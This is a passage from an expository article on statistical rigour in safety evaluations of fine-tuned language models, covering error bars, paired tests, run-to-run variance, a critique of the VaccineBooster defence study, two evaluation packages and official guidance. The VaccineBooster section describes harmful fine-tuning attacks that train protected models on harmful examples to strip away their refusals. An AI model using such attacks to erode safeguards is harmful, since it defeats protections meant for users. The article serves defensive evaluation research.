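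Readers can account for selection only if they know every setting the team tried, including the discarded ones, and the rule for choosing checkpoints. Each error bar needs a label specifying whether it shows a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether it covers new seeds, new prompts or both.

Here is a filled-in report for one hypothetical setting of method B, using the five safety scores from the earlier comparison of averages.

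| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training | LoRA, three passes, 10% safety examples |
| Runs | Five; the seed set the example order and the adapter's starting weights |
| Harmful answers | 32, 20, 28, 44 and 16 of 400 |
| Skill, same order | 70, 71, 69, 71 and 69% of 1,000 questions |
| Prompts | 400, with wording and all 2,000 labels in a public file |
| Decoding | One answer per prompt, temperature 0.7, at most 512 tokens |
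| Judge | Llama Guard 3, default instructions; readers disagreed with it on 4 of 100 random answers |
| Settings tried | 5, 10 and 20% safety examples, five runs each, all in the file |
| Checkpoint | The last one of each run, a rule fixed in advance |
| Average harmful-response rate | 7.0% (95% interval 3.5–10.5%, new seeds and prompts) |
| Average skill | 70.0% (95% interval 67.4–72.6%, new seeds and questions) |

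The intervals assume that the choice of prompts adds a variance of 1.0 squared points to the safety average, and that the choice of questions adds 1.5 to the skill average. If the intervals covered only new seeds, the safety interval would hardly change (3.6–10.4%), but the skill interval would shrink by half (68.8–71.2%). A reader who didn't know which kind of interval the plot showed could badly misjudge the uncertainty in skill.

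Most of these entries come from a spreadsheet with one row per run and prompt. Researchers have seldom kept filling in long forms, so publishing the spreadsheet is more reliable.

### Checking a paper that leaves most of this out

Many papers print only one percentage per setting. Checking a published frontier starts with converting these percentages back into counts, as Chandrahas did for published MMLU scores. With fewer than 1,000 prompts, a rate printed to one decimal place corresponds to only one count.

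A Wilson interval around each count gives the least uncertainty the score can have if the prompts are independent. For two models tested on the same prompts, the totals also limit what a paired test could find. Suppose one model gives d more harmful answers than the other. The claim of a difference is strongest if the safer model fails only on prompts where the other fails too. The two then disagree on just d prompts, all in the same direction, and the coin-toss test gives a p-value of

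2 × 0.5^d

The smallest possible p-value in this test is 0.063 for a gap of five prompts and 0.031 for six. A gap of five prompts or fewer therefore can't be significant at the 5% level, however many prompts the test set has.

The evidence that two models differ in safety is weakest if they never fail on the same prompt. The checkpoints of A and B gave 48 and 32 harmful answers, so the p-value must lie between 0.00003 and 0.09, depending on how many prompts both failed. The totals alone don't establish whether the difference is significant, but the prompt-by-prompt table gives a p-value of about 0.02.

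Next, the reader accounts for variation between training runs, using a standard deviation S from published repeat runs with similar training and similar rates. With one run per method and unlimited prompts, a gap has to exceed about 2.8 × S to be significant. That is about 2 points if S is 0.7, as in DACE, and about 8 points if S is 3. A claim is unresolved if the gap is not significant even with the smallest plausible S, and it probably holds if the gap is significant with the largest. If the result changes within that range, the reader should say which value of S the claim depends on.

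If one method had more tries than the other, the reader also subtracts the gain expected from picking the best try. If the paper doesn't report the number of tries, the reader can't make this correction, and even a significant gap may be partly due to selection.

A claim is resolved if it passes all these steps, unresolved if the interval includes zero, and not assessable if the paper lacks a number or comparison needed for the check.

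### The VaccineBooster study

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined two earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning. Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing when its internal representations are slightly disturbed. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and adjusts the weights so that such steps have less effect. The combination, VaccineBooster, does both in every training step.

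They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B and then attacked the protected model by training it on 500 harmful examples. The safety test had ten prompts, such as a request for help making fake IDs. They ran each setting once without fixing the seed, and sampled the models' answers at temperature 0.7. They retrained only the default VaccineBooster setting, for a later experiment.

| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score | Resilience score |
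|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 2 of 10 | 0.315 | 72 |
| VaccineBooster, repeated | 4 of 10 | 0.329 | 81 |
| Vaccine only | 3 of 10 | 0.411 | 69.5 |
| Booster only | 5 of 10 | 0.401 | 82 |

The moderation score comes from OpenAI's content filter and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. The resilience score is Akram and colleagues' own summary of refusals and harmful keywords. From the main comparison, they describe a trade-off in which VaccineBooster gives the least harmful content and Booster alone preserves the most refusals. They present this as an observed pattern, not a statistically resolved effect.

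The check supports their caution. Booster alone refused three more prompts than VaccineBooster, so the lowest p-value a paired test could give is 0.25. Akram and colleagues treated the two sets of answers as unrelated and calculated 0.35. They estimate that distinguishing 50% from 20% would take about 40 prompts per defence, and distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred.

If the true refusal rate is 30%, chance in ten answers alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 14.5 points, so refusals could easily jump from 20% to 40% between two tests even if training were stable. The repeat shows that the whole measurement is noisy, but not how much of the noise comes from training. In the closest published repeats, attacks by Nguyen and colleagues on protected Llama-2-7B models, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.8 to 20 points. A value near the bottom of that range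 would add little to the uncertainty from using only ten prompts.

The repeat also affects the experiment on λ, the setting for Booster's strength. Four values of λ gave refusal rates of 30, 40, 30 and 30%, and the 40% is the default's rate in the repeated run. With the first run's 20%, the default would have been the worst of the four instead of the best. Picking the highest of four equally good settings on a ten-prompt test would overstate its refusal rate by roughly 15 points on average.

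The team considers its clearest trend to be the effect of ρ, the size of the disturbance in the Vaccine part. As ρ rose through four values from 0.5 to 4, the moderation scores were 0.340, 0.352, 0.329 and 0.221, and the number of flagged answers fell from five to three. If ρ had no effect, the largest of the four values would still get the lowest score by chance a quarter of the time.

VaccineBooster's lead on the moderation score looks more solid, since its two runs differ by 0.014 and Booster alone is 0.086 behind the first run. But with two runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between runs is about 0.004 to 0.3, if the scores are normally distributed. The paper also reports only the average over the ten prompts, so readers can't calculate how much the choice of prompts matters.

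The resilience score rose by 9 points between the two runs of the same setting. Two extra refusals account for 5 points. The other 4 come from a higher keyword score before the attack, which makes the attack appear less damaging. Akram and colleagues explain that the keyword score is also misleading. A refusal that contains the words "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scores 30, while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words scores 0. For these reasons, they don't rank the defences by resilience.

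| Claim or question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training weakens refusals under all three defences | 10 refusals before; 2, 3 and 5 after | Resolved |
| Booster alone keeps more refusals than VaccineBooster | 5 against 2, or against 4 in the repeat | Unresolved |
| A larger ρ reduces flagged answers | 5 of 10 at the smallest value, 3 of 10 at the largest | Unresolved |
| VaccineBooster's answers are the least harmful | Averages only, with no spread across prompts | Not assessable |
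| VaccineBooster beats ordinary safety training | No undefended model for comparison | Not assessable |
| The defence preserves task skill | No skill test | Not assessable |

The loss of refusals is clear even with ten prompts. Every model refused all ten before the attack, so all the changes went in one direction and the totals are enough to compute an exact paired test. The p-values are 0.008 for VaccineBooster, 0.016 for Vaccine and 0.06 for Booster. The three models were trained separately, and each lost at least half of its refusals.

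To their credit, Akram and colleagues list the ten prompts and the keywords, report both runs of the default setting, and calculate the main intervals and tests themselves, which makes this check possible. Their practical advice is less cautious than their statistics. They suggest VaccineBooster with a larger ρ or λ for services that mainly want to avoid harmful content, and Booster alone where visible refusals matter, but ten prompts are too few to support that choice. The study also has no skill axis. Its trade-off is between two measures of safety, so it can't be placed on a skill–safety plot.

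### What evalci and evalstats compute

Two free Python packages do much of the arithmetic. One, evalci by Chandrahas, reads a table with one row per question and model. It calculates Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and bootstrap intervals, runs paired and unpaired tests, corrects for multiple comparisons and estimates how many questions a test needs. An optional column identifies repeated answers to the same question, and a clustered bootstrap resamples those answers together.

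The package has no column for training runs. If a user enters five runs per method as repeated answers, the resulting interval treats the five seeds as fixed, which repeats the pooling error. Entering each run as a separate model avoids this error, but the package then compares ten checkpoints rather than two methods. Its power calculation gives the number of questions needed, but not the number of runs.

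Arawjo's evalstats chooses its methods automatically from the type and amount of data. It reports simultaneous intervals for all pairs, groups conditions that can't be separated statistically, and corrects for judge errors if the user supplies hand labels. Given a second score, such as cost or response time, it marks each condition as on the frontier, dominated or ambiguous. This is close to what a skill–safety plot needs, but the bootstrap resamples the two scores together. That suits scores from the same items, whereas skill and safety scores usually come from separate sets of questions.

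The *evalstats* package accepts a column for runs, but it uses "run" to mean another round of answers from the same model. According to the project page for version 0.2.0, its bootstrap draws prompts and then draws runs separately within each prompt. This is correct for independent answers, but a training seed has a shared effect on many prompts, and drawing runs separately for each prompt averages that effect away. For method C's five training runs, this procedure would give a standard error of about 1.4 points instead of 1.9.

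Arawjo has not yet published a validation of the intervals for repeated runs, and the judge correction doesn't work with data from repeated runs. The package also prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would reasonably give no results for VaccineBooster's ten prompts. Because of this minimum, a team would need at least 15 runs to work around the repeated-runs problem by entering each run's average as one item.

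Both packages are useful for comparing finished checkpoints, but Welch's test is better for comparing methods with a few runs each, and any general statistics package includes it.

### What official guidance and checklists ask for

Government guidance now recommends error bars, though mainly for tests of finished models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, which matches Wilson's formula. The institute says a second model with 87 correct answers may not be better, because the intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals are weak grounds for that conclusion in general, but it holds here because a gap of four questions can't be significant even in a paired test.

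A more detailed guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends standard errors or intervals, several answers per question and a power analysis to choose the number of questions. It also tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the settings they tried and discarded, and tune on different questions from those used for the final score. However, the guide does not cover refusal testing, so much of it applies to safety frontiers only by analogy.

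Neither document asks for repeated training runs. That makes sense for an outside evaluator, who receives one finished model, but a team could follow all this advice and still compare two fine-tuning methods on one seed each.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary and invited comments until the end of March. According to Arawjo, the draft calls for confidence intervals. A related NIST report, AI 800-3, applies mixed-effects models to the scores of 22 commercially available models on three benchmarks and splits the variance into its sources. It could not measure the variance from training seeds, because outsiders can't retrain those models.

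The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a question on whether a paper reports error bars and which sources of variation they capture, such as random initialization. Authors may answer no if they justify it, and the instructions list the cost of computing as an acceptable reason. The checklist therefore encourages disclosure but does not require repeated runs.

Practice falls well short of this advice. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers that introduced benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. The rate may differ for papers on safe fine-tuning.

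### Would strict rules shut out small teams?

Requiring five runs per point would be hard on university groups that fine-tune large models, and reviewers who applied the rule mechanically would favour rich laboratories. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges the difficulty and leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritise.

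Most of the reporting list takes no extra computing. A team with one run per setting already has the labels, the decoding settings, the judge's version and the list of settings it tried. Generating repeated answers to the same prompts also takes little compute compared with training. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) found that testing the same models twice removed about 83% of the ranking reversals seen with single tests. Running three tests instead of one reduced the standard error by only about 5%, so repeated answers made the rankings steadier but left most of the uncertainty in the scores.

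Repeated training would also have been practical in the VaccineBooster study. All of its experiments, which comprised ten training runs, took about three hours on one A100 graphics processor. Training each of the nine settings five times would have taken about 14 hours, plus the time to run a longer list of prompts.

A stronger worry is that strict reviewers might punish disclosure. If Akram and colleagues had left out their repeated run, readers would have seen resilience scores of 72 and 82 with no sign that the lower one could also have been 81, and the paper would have looked more conclusive despite containing less evidence. Reviewers who reject a paper for the noise its repeated runs reveal, but accept a similar one without repeats, teach researchers to run each setting once.

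It is better to require full disclosure from everyone and let the number of runs limit what a paper may claim. One run per method can support a claim about the two checkpoints compared, and it can also contribute to the larger question of how the methods compare. If five small teams each train one run at the same published setting and release their labels on the same prompts, others can combine the results into a five-run estimate, which will also reflect any differences between the laboratories.
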